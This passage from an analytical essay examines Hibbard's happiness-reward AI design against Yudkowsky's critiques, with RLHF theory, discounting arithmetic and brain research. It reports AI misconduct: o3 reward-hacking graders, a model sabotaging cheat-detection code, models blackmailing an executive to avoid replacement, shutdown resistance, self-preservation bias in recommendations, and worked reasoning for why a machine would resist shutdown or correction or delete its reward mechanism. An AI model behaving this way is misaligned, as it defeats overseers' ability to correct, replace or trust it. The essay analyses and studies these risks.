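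Hibbard also misremembered the text. On 15 June he wrote that he had used the phrase "supervised learning" in 2001 to mean reinforcement by outside trainers, not neural networks. The phrase does not occur in the column, and his explanation would not have helped him much anyway, because a trainer who rewards the machine for calling a face happy and punishes it for calling the same face unhappy gives it the same information as a label.

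### A recognizer that keeps learning

By 2004, Hibbard no longer wanted the recognizer to be fixed. He argued in that year's paper that the world would keep changing, especially under the influence of intelligent machines, so it would be safer for the machine to keep learning to recognize people and their happiness. He proposed one set of learning processes to recognize humans and their happiness, which would be rewarded when the people it currently recognized agreed with it. A second set would learn how to behave, and would be rewarded when the first set recognized people as happy.

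The reconstruction replaces the frozen *h* with *h*ₜ, which changes over time. In June 2006 Hibbard explained one advantage of this. People might be happier if they could take on other physical forms, and a machine with a fixed recognizer might no longer count them as people. By then he had rejected hard-wired recognition. He said he would intervene if someone wanted to build a superintelligence from the 2001 design, though he was not sure it would inevitably fail.

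Continued learning deals with part of Yudkowsky's own example, so he was too harsh in seeing "no relevant difference" between the designs. When the first molecular smiley face appears, people can tell the machine that it doesn't count, and the machine can drop Rule B. This would work well if the machine's early mistakes were small, visible and left people time to respond.

It leaves two difficulties. One is that the people who correct the recognizer are the ones it currently recognizes as people. If it mistakes a few objects for people, the real people can outvote them and correct the error. But if it has mistaken 100 billion talking dolls for people, the world's eight billion humans have only about 7% of the votes, and the dolls may all vote that dolls are people.

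The other difficulty is that the machine also has to recognize agreement. Yudkowsky imagined tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", which the machine might mistake for people approving of its definition of happiness. Hibbard's paper contains a partial answer that he did not use in his reply. Only human happiness would reinforce the machine's behavior in the outside world, so the processes rewarded for agreement would have no way to build speakers.

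The processes that control behavior might still have a reason to interfere with corrections to the recognizer, depending on whether the machine judges its plans by the current version or a future one, which Hibbard did not specify. If the machine uses the current version, it has a reason to resist correction, because a corrected recognizer might lead it to abandon plans that score well now. If it uses the future version, it has a reason to steer people toward a definition of happiness that is easy to satisfy. Continued learning therefore makes Hibbard's design better able to tolerate small errors, but it does not protect people from a machine that can prevent or manipulate their corrections.

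### Learned rewards in practice

Hibbard's two stages have since become ordinary engineering. Companies that train chatbots often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a network called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. If it gives answers *A* and *B* the scores *s*(*A*) and *s*(*B*), the usual formula for the probability that a person will prefer *A* is

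1 / (1 + exp(*s*(*B*) − *s*(*A*))).

If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible. The chatbot then learns by reinforcement to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Engineers usually add a penalty for straying too far from how the chatbot wrote before this reinforcement learning.

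Paul Christiano and colleagues helped establish this method in 2017 by teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define in a formula. They needed about 900 human comparisons. In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human judges to be grasping it.

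Their experiments also tested something close to Hibbard's change of mind. The researchers normally kept collecting judgments while the agent learned, but in one version they collected them all at the beginning, and this worked badly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same long rally. The early judgments had covered only part of what mattered, and the agent's behavior soon moved beyond them. This is good evidence that a recognizer that keeps learning is better than a fixed one, at least while people can still correct the agent.

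In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimizing a language model too strongly against a reward model. Human judges would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimized a language model for a smaller model's scores while tracking the large model's scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

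For the simplest method, which generates many answers and keeps the one that the small model likes best, they fitted the large model's score with the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the optimization has moved the answers from where they started, and α and β are constants. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back where it began at *d* = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for instance, the best score is 2.5, at *d* = 5, and by *d* = 10 the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models gave better results, but they did not eliminate the effect.

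Engineers can respond by stopping training early, and the penalty for straying serves a similar purpose. Hibbard's machine would have neither protection, because he expected it to keep learning for as long as it ran, and the benefits he hoped for would require behavior very different from anything people had seen.

Engineers have also tried to reward satisfaction. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2021), Xu, Badam and colleagues looked for ways to train a recommendation system by reinforcement to satisfy its users. Clicks and viewing time are a poor guide to satisfaction, so the researchers also used surveys in which people rated what they had watched or read. They treated the ratings as a proxy for satisfaction, which is more modest than Hibbard's claim to be rewarding happiness.

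OpenAI had a worse experience in April 2025, when it released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. It withdrew the update within days. In training the model, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up is about the closest thing to a smile that a chatbot can receive. OpenAI concluded that the new reward had weakened another one that had been holding flattery in check.

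Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high score without doing what its engineers wanted. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had done this in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one run, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned it as its own. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behavior was what the user had intended, and o3 answered no every time.

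This weakens the objection that Hibbard and Loosemore shared, because o3 could distinguish doing the task from fooling the scorer and still fooled the scorer. However, o3 was cheating on programming tasks, and nobody had trained it to care about people's happiness, so these results do not show how often a machine like Hibbard's would cheat.

Reward hacking may also affect a machine's other behavior. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. When they later asked it to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehavior, though it still cheated. The researchers set out to produce cheating, so the 12% is not an estimate of how often ordinary models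 would sabotage such work.

### The Era of Experience

In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, published the chapter "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They expect future machines to learn mainly by acting in the world instead of imitating human text, and sketch a way to keep such machines working for people. Their design is much closer to the one in Hibbard's 2004 paper, which cites Sutton's textbook, than to his 2001 version.

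They propose a neural network that takes in the machine's interactions with its user and surroundings and outputs a single number as the reward. The network would draw on measurements of the world, which could include health, income, pleasure and pain, among many others. It would adjust the reward according to how satisfied users said they were. In a podcast, Silver imagined a machine whose overall goal was human well-being and which understood people's "distress signals and their happiness signals". It would change course if it started making so many paperclips that people became distressed.

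The main difference is that Silver and Sutton begin with what a particular user asks for, while Hibbard wanted one reward that covered everybody's happiness. In their approach, a machine helping someone get fit would be rewarded for a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps, and one helping someone learn Spanish would be rewarded for exam results. Silver was also more cautious, saying that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

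Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the plan would produce a machine indifferent to whether people live or die. To raise its reward, it might attach a step counter to a paint shaker, force its user to exercise, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. If people's happiness signals were part of the reward, it could make people produce them. Byrnes thinks adjusting the reward would not help, because every reward the network could choose by combining a hundred measurements would be dangerous.

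For now, engineers can switch off a machine that misbehaves, change its reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and making money, until a machine can plan well enough to see the engineers as an obstacle. Silver could reply that by then the machine would have spent years learning from people who could still correct it, and would have learned to care about them. But a machine that only wanted good ratings would also behave well during those years.

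Byrnes describes how a reinforcement learner usually chooses a plan by its own learned estimate of the plan's value and receives the actual reward only afterward, which helps Hibbard's proposal a little. Many people refuse an addictive drug for this reason, even though they would find it very rewarding. Hibbard's refusal to swap his wife for a doll could work the same way. A machine that had learned to value human company and conversation might reject a plan to build smiling dolls, even though its recognizer would reward it for building them.

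This would be lucky, because engineers do not know how to choose which early lessons a machine will keep. The machine's refusal might also be fragile. If it ever made a few dolls, perhaps as toys for children, and its recognizer mistook them for happy people, the reward would train it to make more.

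## Predicting long-term happiness

A recognizer measures happiness from how people look and sound now, but the benefits of many kind acts take months or years to show. If a machine nags a man into seeing a doctor about a mole, he will be annoyed that day but may live thirty years longer. Hibbard based his account of how a machine could predict such long-term effects on brain research.

### Which act earned the reward?

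Suppose the machine finds a woman a new apartment in March, a better job in April and a choir to join in May, and by September she is much happier. A learner that strengthens whatever it did just before a reward would credit something it did in September, such as reminding her to buy milk.

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of tracing a reward back to the behavior that caused it. According to Hibbard's poster *Why Are We Conscious?* (2002), the problem is hard because rewards come late, several actions come before them, and the causal relations are complex. For example, the choir may have helped only because the new apartment was close to the rehearsals. Even if each act either affected her mood or didn't, ten acts would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 explanations of her good mood, but the machine can observe her September only once.

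Irregular delays add to the difficulty. If a reward always came two seconds after the act that earned it, the learner could look back two seconds to find that act, but with a choir the delay varies.

### The brain's solution for short delays

Temporal-difference learning is a partial solution. The learner keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward will follow each situation, and at every step it calculates an error:

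δ = *r* + γ*V*(next situation) − *V*(present situation).

Here *r* is the reward the learner has just received and γ, as before, is the weight on later rewards, called the discount factor. If δ is positive, the result was better than expected, and the learner raises its estimate.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets some juice, worth 1, and let γ be 1. At first the monkey doesn't expect the juice, so the error δ is 1 when it arrives. After many repetitions, the monkey expects the juice as soon as the light comes on. The juice now produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0, while the light, which the monkey could not foresee, produces an error of 1. If the light comes on and no juice follows, the error is −1 when the juice was due.

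Some brain cells that release dopamine behave much like δ. *How the Basal Ganglia Use Parallel Excitatory and Inhibitory Learning Pathways* (Brown, Bullock and Grossberg, 1999), which Hibbard cited for the brain's mechanism, models such cells in the midbrain's substantia nigra pars compacta. After training, the cells respond immediately to an unexpected cue but no longer to the reward it predicts. According to a review, *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape*, they also fire less than usual when an expected reward fails to arrive. Dopamine strengthens connections between brain cells, so a burst at the right moment can reinforce what the animal has just done.

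In Brown and colleagues' model, one pathway learns to excite the dopamine cells when the cue appears, and another learns to inhibit them when the reward is due. The second pathway therefore has to learn the delay between cue and reward. A later paper on the same circuit, *Neural Dynamics of Autistic Repetitive Behaviors and Fragile X Syndrome*, argues that without this timing, individuals could not learn from changing patterns of reward. Hibbard presented Brown's team's model as evidence for temporal-difference learning, although other researchers class it as an alternative to that theory.

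The review also describes a rival idea, that the dopamine signal helps an animal distinguish events it may have caused from events with other causes. An animal would still need to make this distinction before it could credit any outcome to its own actions.

Hibbard noted that a learner can work backward through a sequence of actions, using the predicted reward for one action as the reward for the action before. But he thought brains had shown this kind of learning only for simple skills with short, predictable delays. That limit seems to come from the brain's timing circuits, not from the method. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro used temporal-difference learning to train a backgammon program that played almost as well as the best humans, although it received a reward only at the end of each game. Backgammon is easier than the choir case because the program had the full board position after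 every move, so it could pass credit back from position to position. In the choir case, the machine fails to observe or record much of what happens to the woman between May and September.

### Consciousness as a simulator

Hibbard proposed that brains learn across long delays by imagining events. A man can imagine an argument with his boss and its likely consequences in half a minute, even if the real consequences would take a year. This brings the act and its result close enough together for the brain's mechanism for short delays to connect them. In support, Hibbard cited the neuroscientist Roland Suri, who pointed to indirect evidence that dopamine also plays a part in learning from an internal model and suggested that the model represents events on a compressed time scale. Suri (2001) also reported simulations in which a dopamine-like error signal was effective for learning sensorimotor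 skills.

Hibbard identified this simulator with consciousness. While we are awake, it is mostly attached to our senses and fills in details, and he thought this filling in explained some illusions and false memories. It detaches when we dream, remember or imagine. This lets a chess player explore the same position many times without losing a game.

In Hibbard's 2004 slide *Brain evolution*, the first nerve cells connect sensing to acting, and later animals learn which responses lead to food or injury. When rewards come long after the behavior that earned them, animals need to simulate the world to learn efficiently. Hibbard also cited the psychologist Jeffrey Gray, who argued that the brain constantly compares what it perceives with what it predicted and directs conscious attention to mismatches. For example, someone learning to drive thinks about every gear change but later hardly notices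 them.

A 1998 experiment by Robert Clark and Larry Squire gives the idea some support. They played people a tone and then blew a puff of air into their eyes. When the tone lasted until the puff, people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they had noticed that the puff followed it. When there was a gap of a second or less between the two, only people who had noticed the connection learned to blink at the tone. Other researchers have disputed how firm this link between noticing and learning is, and the gaps in the experiment were far shorter than a summer.

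Hibbard's argument explains why a brain would simulate the future, but not why doing so should feel like anything. Chess programs examine millions of possible future positions, and few people think they are conscious. His design needs a simulator that predicts accurately, and the simulator would work equally well in a machine that felt nothing.

### Practicing in a model

Computer scientists already had a version of the simulator. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns to predict the result and reward of each action, then uses these predictions to choose its behavior. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from about 1990, worked much as Hibbard thought brains do. It learned a model from real experience, generated imaginary experience from the model, and applied the same learning rule to both kinds of experience.

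In their 1998 textbook, Sutton and Andrew Barto tested Dyna in a small maze. The program needed about 25 trips to find a nearly optimal route without imaginary practice, but only about three when it took 50 imaginary steps for each real one. Hibbard did not mention this work in his texts of 2001 and 2002, but in 2004 he cited the textbook for the point that planning can help solve the credit assignment problem. His own contributions were the claim about consciousness and the plan to use the technique to serve human happiness.

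In the 2005 essay, Hibbard distinguished planning from using plans to learn. Most chess programs of the time searched for a good move but did not learn from the search. A human player who loses can use her plan to work out which decision was the mistake, and Hibbard thought people did this better than any existing program. In 2023 Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced DreamerV3, a program that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practicing inside a model of the game it had built from experience. Collecting diamonds takes a long chain of steps, so Hibbard was right that simulation could help with delayed rewards.

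A simulator is only as good as its model, and small errors accumulate. Suppose a model predicts each day correctly with probability 0.99, given the day before, and one mistake spoils everything after it. Its forecast for ten days ahead will be right about 90% of the time, but its forecast for a year ahead only

0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 2.6%

of the time. Hibbard knew this problem from his work on weather data. In the 2005 essay he compared the limits of predicting society to the limits of weather forecasting, and he added that minds are especially hard to predict because they make predictions themselves. He was explaining why people cannot foresee life after superintelligence, but the same difficulty would affect a machine trying to foresee people. It would not be helpless, since a doctor can predict that smoking will shorten a patient's life without knowing what he will do next Tuesday. But it would do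 better at such broad forecasts than at tracing how one conversation will affect a marriage.

### Paying for forecasts

Hibbard borrowed the idea of forecasting from investors and proposed using the machine's predictions of happiness as its "emotional values". Taken literally, this makes the forecast itself the reward.

An investor may buy a share because her program predicts a rise, but she profits only if the price goes up. If her bank paid her according to the forecast instead, she would earn the most with a program that always predicted a rise.

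Rewarding changes in the forecast would be safer. Suppose the machine forecasts that a man with a bad back will average 0.2 on a happiness scale next year. It finds him a good physiotherapist and raises its forecast to 0.5, so it immediately earns 0.3, credited to the appointment. If he recovers as expected, it earns nothing more. If the treatment fails, the forecast drops back to 0.2 and the machine loses the 0.3. Overly optimistic forecasts therefore earn no lasting reward, as long as later observations correct them. The design in Hibbard's 2004 paper would help because it rewards the processes that learn the simulation model for accuracy, not for favorable forecasts.

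The comparison with investors also makes forecasting happiness look easier than it is. A programmer can test a new market-forecasting program on decades of daily prices, but no comparable record of a person's happiness exists. The machine can check its forecasts only against its recognizer's later scores, so it learns to predict those scores, including the mistaken ones. To check a prediction about how a woman will feel about her life in twenty years, it must either wait twenty years or rely on data from people who grew up under different conditions.

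### How much the future counts

Even with a perfect forecast, the machine has to decide how to weigh happiness today against happiness later. Suppose a man has quarreled with his sister. The machine can entertain him with stories that make her look ridiculous (act A) or persuade him to call her (act B). With act A, he enjoys himself and scores +1 today, but the quarrel gets worse and he scores −0.3 on each of the next ten days. With act B, the call is awkward and he scores −0.2 today, but he scores +0.2 on each of the next ten days.

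With a discount factor of γ per day, the two acts are worth

A = 1 − 0.3(γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰),

B = −0.2 + 0.2(γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰).

| Discount factor per day | Act A | Act B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.00 | A |
| 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.27 | almost equal |
| 0.95 | −1.29 | 1.32 | B |

The machine has the same recognizer and the same accurate forecast in every row, so only the discount factor determines whether it makes peace in the family. Hibbard did not set a discount factor in his 2001 and 2002 texts. He offered only a comparison with how people balance the present against the future for themselves.

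People do not do this very well. Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies self-control, reports that many experiments have found that people and animals discount the future along a hyperbola. In a simple version, a reward of size *R* after a delay of *D* days is worth

*R* / (1 + *kD*),

where *k* measures impatience. Let *k* be 1, and offer a woman a reward of 5 in ten days or 10 in twelve days. Today these are worth 5/11 ≈ 0.45 and 10/13 ≈ 0.77, so she plans to wait for the larger one. On the tenth day, the smaller reward is worth 5 and the larger one only 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. A machine with a fixed γ of 0.95 would choose the larger reward on both days. If the machine copied people's way of balancing, it would copy this inconsistency too.

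Hibbard later effectively dropped the comparison. In 2004 he wrote that powerful machines must give heavy weight to long-term happiness, and in a 2005 essay he listed a discount rate among the basic parts of any learning process in a mind. He also wrote there that people fail to find happiness partly because they give too much weight to the short term. But he did not propose a specific rate, and choosing one is harder than it looks.

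A factor of 0.95 a day works well in the family quarrel, but it makes happiness a month away count for about a fifth as much as happiness today, and happiness a year away for less than a hundred-millionth. For happiness ten years away to count half as much as today's, the factor would have to be about 0.9998. But a factor very close to 1 is also dangerous. At 0.9999 a day, the machine would accept making everyone one point less happy for five years in return for a permanent gain of 0.25 afterward. Many of the people who suffered would die before the gain made up for their loss. The choice of factor would deserve a long debate in the political process that Hibbard wanted.

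### The baby and its mother

Hibbard thought that the simulator would enrich the machine's values as well as find the way to a reward. In a message of 11 May 2003, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), he wrote that a machine should start with values for simple measures of human happiness. As it learned, these would grow into a model of long-term happiness with many derived values, as a baby's liking for touch, milk and smiles grows into love for its mother. In his 30 May reply to Yudkowsky about mannequins, he wrote that the machine's model would equate happiness with such things as family and freedom.

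Another list member, Durant Schoon (2003), replied by asking, "Why will this elaboration happen?" He wanted a design that would convince people that it would happen, and in the right way. He also said he thought of happiness as a signal that someone has achieved a goal, not as a goal in itself. On that view, a machine that pursues happiness is pursuing the signal instead of the achievement, like a driver who pushes up the needle on the fuel gauge instead of filling the tank.

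In temporal-difference learning, whatever predicts a reward acquires value. A baby that often gets milk after hearing footsteps comes to like footsteps. Hibbard's machine would likewise come to value friendships, because people with friends get higher happiness scores. One advantage, he pointed out, is that the machine's values can change as people's do. If couples stopped enjoying big weddings, the machine would stop arranging them.

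But a derived value lasts only as long as the prediction behind it. If footsteps no longer led to milk, the learner would in time stop caring about footsteps. A man usually still loves his mother long after she has stopped feeding him, so his love is probably not just a derived value. Hibbard's own account of human ethics suggests a better explanation, which is that evolution gave people liking, sympathy and gratitude as rewards in their own right. His machine's conduct, however, would depend on a single kind of reward.

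Harry Harlow's experiments with baby monkeys in the 1950s also bear on the analogy. Harlow gave them two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. The babies spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one, even when only the wire one gave milk. Hibbard was right, then, to include touch among a baby's simple values, but the monkeys became attached to a doll because of those values. He could reply that baby monkeys know very little. An older and more intelligent animal would know that the doll was not its mother, but whether it minded would depend on what it found rewarding.

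### Causes of the reward

Hibbard's word "equate" covers both a machine learning that freedom causes high scores and freedom becoming part of what the machine is trying to achieve. The simulator can do the first by improving the machine's predictions, but it does not do the second, because the recognizer and the rule for combining people's scores stay the same. Even in the 2004 design, where the recognizer keeps learning, it is supposed to change in response to people's agreement, not the simulator's discoveries about what raises the score.

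Suppose the machine has observed that happiness averages 0.6 among free people and 0.2 among people living under tyrants. It will promote freedom. Then its model improves, and the machine discovers a third arrangement, in which it quietly makes all of people's important choices for them and their happiness averages 0.8. It will switch to this arrangement, whereas a less intelligent machine would not have discovered it and would have left people free.

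In a 2002 study, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert let photography students choose one of their own prints to keep. Only some could exchange it later, and they liked their prints less than the students who could not. People did not expect the option to exchange to make a difference. An accurate model of human happiness would include this effect, so a machine rewarded for happiness would have a reason to make more of our decisions irreversible.

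The machine could also raise its reward by choosing what to observe. It scores what it sees and hears, so observing people more often at dinner than at the dentist would increase its reward without changing their lives. Hibbard wrote in the message of 11 May that designers need only make sure a machine's learning and reasoning are accurate and efficient, because safety belongs in its values. But an accurate model would include every cause of a high score, even those the designers would have ruled out if they had thought of them.

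In his later dialogue with Muehlhauser, Hibbard argued that people are good at learning what those close to them value, and that much more intelligent machines should be able to learn it too. This is very likely true, but knowing what someone values doesn't ensure acting in their interest. A confidence trickster often knows a lonely widow's values better than her children do, and uses that knowledge to take her savings.

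Hibbard has one good piece of evidence that a learner can come to value a means for its own sake. The agents that learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys they didn't need. A machine might become attached to human freedom in the same way and keep protecting it when doing so no longer increased its reward. But nobody planned the agents' attachment to keys, and collecting extra ones took time they could have spent opening chests. Enough further training on levels where they didn't need the extra keys would probably have removed the attachment.

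### The charge of a stimulus-response loop

Hibbard's reply that Yudkowsky's mannequin-making machine was only a loop of stimulus and response addresses one kind of failure well. A machine that reacts only to the next smile will always choose act A, and will recommend a third slice of cake to anyone who looks pleased by the second. With foresight and a high enough discount factor, it would do neither, and it would also reject a drug whose pleasure soon gives way to misery.

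However, the machine Yudkowsky described waited until it could win, which required a simulator. He objected to the machine's goal, and better planning does not answer that objection.

Foresight can even make things worse. For example, a machine could choose between helping people live good lives, which earns a reward of 0.7 a day, and a scheme that fools the recognizer. People resist the scheme for ten days, during which the machine's reward is −1 a day. After that, nobody is happy, but the recognizer gives a score of 1 every day forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, the scheme is worth about 3.9 and the good lives are worth 14, so the machine helps people. With a factor of 0.99, which gives later rewards more weight, the scheme is worth about 81 and the good lives are worth 70, so the machine chooses the scheme.

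Hibbard may have been confident that an intelligent machine would see the absurdity of fooling its own recognizer because he was judging the machine by human goals. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, suggested that people measure stupidity by distance from their own goals, because they use all their intelligence to pursue those goals, and admitted that he had made the same mistake for some years. A machine that fools its own recognizer looks stupid to us even though it has done extremely well by the standard of its reward.

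Hibbard's theory of mind gives the machine no standard other than its reward. In his reply, Hibbard (2006) wrote that reason is part of the simulation model that brains evolved to solve the credit assignment problem. If so, reason exists to find ways to get rewards, and a machine that reasons better will get more of them. It might notice that its reward no longer matches what people care about, but that would be just one more fact in its simulation of the world.

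## Machines with no interests of their own

A machine rewarded for human happiness might still serve people badly if it also pursued its own interests, so Hibbard wanted designers to leave out any values that served those interests. On a slide titled *No Self-interest Value for Machines*, he called machines without such values "very unlike humans, whose emotions are selfish".

### Why he thought selfishness was optional

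Natural selection made animals selfish, but people design machines. Hibbard argued in 2005 that people must accept the competitive motives they evolved with but can choose the motives of machines.

In a December 2002 message to the SL4 list, Hibbard also wrote that people's altruism mostly depends on social pressure, which very powerful people can ignore. He thought social pressure would have even less effect on a superintelligent machine, so nothing would restrain a selfish one.

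For the same reason, Hibbard feared superintelligent people. In the conference paper, he called the eventual pressure to engineer human genes for intelligence "the greatest danger faced by humanity". He expected scientists to find it much easier to make people more intelligent than to make them unselfish. In the column, he considered people who move their minds into machines and bring their selfish emotions with them. He proposed building love for all humans into their new brains, and thought its constant reinforcement would make them unlearn their selfishness. If that would work, a strong enough reward could overcome a mind's existing self-interest, and leaving self-interest out of a machine would be a precaution rather than a necessity.

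Giving superintelligent machines no interests of their own is a sensible precaution because people would not understand the machines well enough to judge their advice. A patient whose surgeon earns more by operating can ask another surgeon for a second opinion. If a superintelligent machine had a stake in its advice, people could get a second opinion only from another machine they did not understand.

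Hibbard would have replaced a machine's selfish want for human company with a reward for when people want to be with it, to protect those who, like the film star Greta Garbo, want to be alone. But this reward still depends on how people feel about the machine. If a widower would be just as happy playing cards with his neighbor as with the machine, it gives the machine a reason to discourage the card game, which a reward for his happiness would not.

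### Self-interest as a means

Hibbard expected the machines to develop some self-interest anyway. A machine that wants to make people happy will want better predictions of what makes them happy, so it will learn to improve its own simulations. He thought such interests would be safe because they derive from human interests "and hence subordinate" to them.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued that intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, but that a superintelligence would value its own survival and the stability of its preferences whatever its goal. A machine whose only goal is to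 water a garden has a derived interest in running all summer, securing the water supply and stopping anyone from reprogramming it to mow the lawn.

Omohundro wrote that these drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Hibbard's design leaves out innate selfishness, but that does not counteract a drive that arises from the machine's other goals.

The arithmetic of shutdown shows how this could happen. Let the machine earn 0.7 a day for as long as it runs, with a discount factor of 0.9998 a day. Its future is then worth

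0.7 / (1 − 0.9998) = 3,500.

If the engineers switch the machine off, it receives no more reward. If it stops them, people might be furious for thirty days and score −1 a day instead of 0.7, which lowers the machine's total reward by about 30 × 1.7 = 51. It still gains by resisting, even though its own welfare is not part of the calculation.

A better design would count people's happiness whether or not the machine was there to see it. If the machine predicted that a successor would raise the average to 0.8, it would value being replaced at 4,000 and would help the engineers. In this case Hibbard is right that the machine's interest in survival is subordinate to its reward. But engineers may want to replace a machine because its recognizer is wrong, and the machine would use that same recognizer to judge its successor. If it scored the successor's world at only 0.5, it would value replacement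 at 2,500 and resist, so even a subordinate interest in survival can be dangerous when the reward is wrong.

Resources raise a similar problem, because a machine can nearly always use more of them to improve its predictions. In 2012 Hibbard responded to the fear that a machine might kill people to use their atoms. He argued that it would gather atoms only as far as doing so served its values, and that any reasonable person would give such a massacre the worst possible value. This argument works for the massacre if the machine's values match people's, but it works less well for smaller intrusions. For example, hidden cameras in every bedroom would improve forecasts of marital happiness without making people who didn't know about them any less happy.

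### Experiments on self-preservation

Researchers have begun to test whether AI models try to preserve themselves. In June 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which models managed email at a fictional company. Each model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Many models still blackmailed him when told that the replacement would pursue the same goal, so the blackmail is hard to explain as a means to that goal.

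The experimenters had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. In a version where Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was a test, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in about 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested. The experiment shows that models can behave this way, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so at work.

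Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a test environment from Palisade Research in which models had reportedly resisted shutdown. The team read the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting.

The team had good reason to doubt that the model wanted to survive for its own sake. But resisting shutdown to finish a task is the kind of derived self-interest that Hibbard considered safe. A clear instruction solved the problem because developers train such models to follow instructions, but Hibbard's machine would obey an order to shut down only if it predicted that doing so would make people happier.

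In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tried to detect self-preservation without asking models about it. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing one AI system with another that scores up to five percentage points better on standard tests. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended itself both times. The test scores didn't change between the two judgments, so a consistent model would have a rate of zero.

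Of the 23 models, 13 had rates above 40%. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |
| Mistral Nemo Instruct | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

A model that answered by tossing a coin would have a rate of 25%, so the lower figures need careful interpretation. Such a model would also show the opposite inconsistency, arguing against itself in both roles, just as often. Migliarini and colleagues report that this was extremely rare, so chance does not explain the high rates.

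The models were most biased when the new system was less than two points better. In the role of the old system, they invented switching costs and operational risks, but in the role of the new one, they dismissed the same costs. More reasoning reduced the bias. For example, gpt-oss-20b's rate fell from 69.8% at its low reasoning setting to 37.9% at its high one. The rate also fell when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the model, and rose when they described the two systems as competitors.

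These results may partly measure how readily a model plays a part, as a lawyer can argue for a landlord or a tenant without wanting to be either. The effect of reasoning fits this interpretation, since a model that reasons longer may rely more on the figures and less on its role. However, a machine that adopts the interests of whatever role it has could cause trouble if its role is to run a company's computers. The large differences between models, including between two successive versions of GPT-5, suggest that training can greatly change this tendency.

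The experiments also weaken the premise that machines have no selfish ancestry. Language models learn from human writing, which often expresses a desire to live. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research on models that acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models may be reproducing a human instinct to protect others, but also considered whether they have a general aversion to harming other agents. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) treats a model's pleas for its own survival as a kind of hallucination that arises when a prompt calls for a self the model does not have. On any of these accounts, behavior that looks like self-interest or loyalty to other machines can appear without an engineer adding it, so Hibbard's designers would have to look for it and remove it.

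### Would the machine keep its reward?

Hibbard expected intelligent machines to help with their own engineering, so his machine could redesign itself. In December 2002 Yudkowsky objected on the SL4 list that a safe design "needs to be stable even given full self-modification", meaning that it must keep its purpose even if it can rewrite any part of its own program. He thought a simple reinforcement learner would fail to do this almost at once.

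He had in mind a machine whose past rewards have given it certain goals, such as protecting friendships. The machine then examines the part of its program that turns new rewards into new goals. Judged by the machine's present goals, that part can only do harm, because a machine with different goals would protect friendships less well. So the machine deletes it. The machine would still have goals, but rewards based on human happiness could no longer correct them.

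Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky might be assuming a "non-robust" kind of reinforcement learning, without a simulation model that connects behavior to later rewards. Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had assumed such a model and did not see how it changed anything. He was right, because a machine with a good simulator could foresee what the deletion would do and so would have a clearer reason to carry it out.

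Hibbard gave a better answer the next day. He wrote that the machine would predict how a proposed change would affect its values and refuse any change that harmed them, so even its self-modification would be "locked into serving human happiness". He added that reinforcement learning was not an optional module, because a brain needs it as long as it cannot predict the world perfectly.

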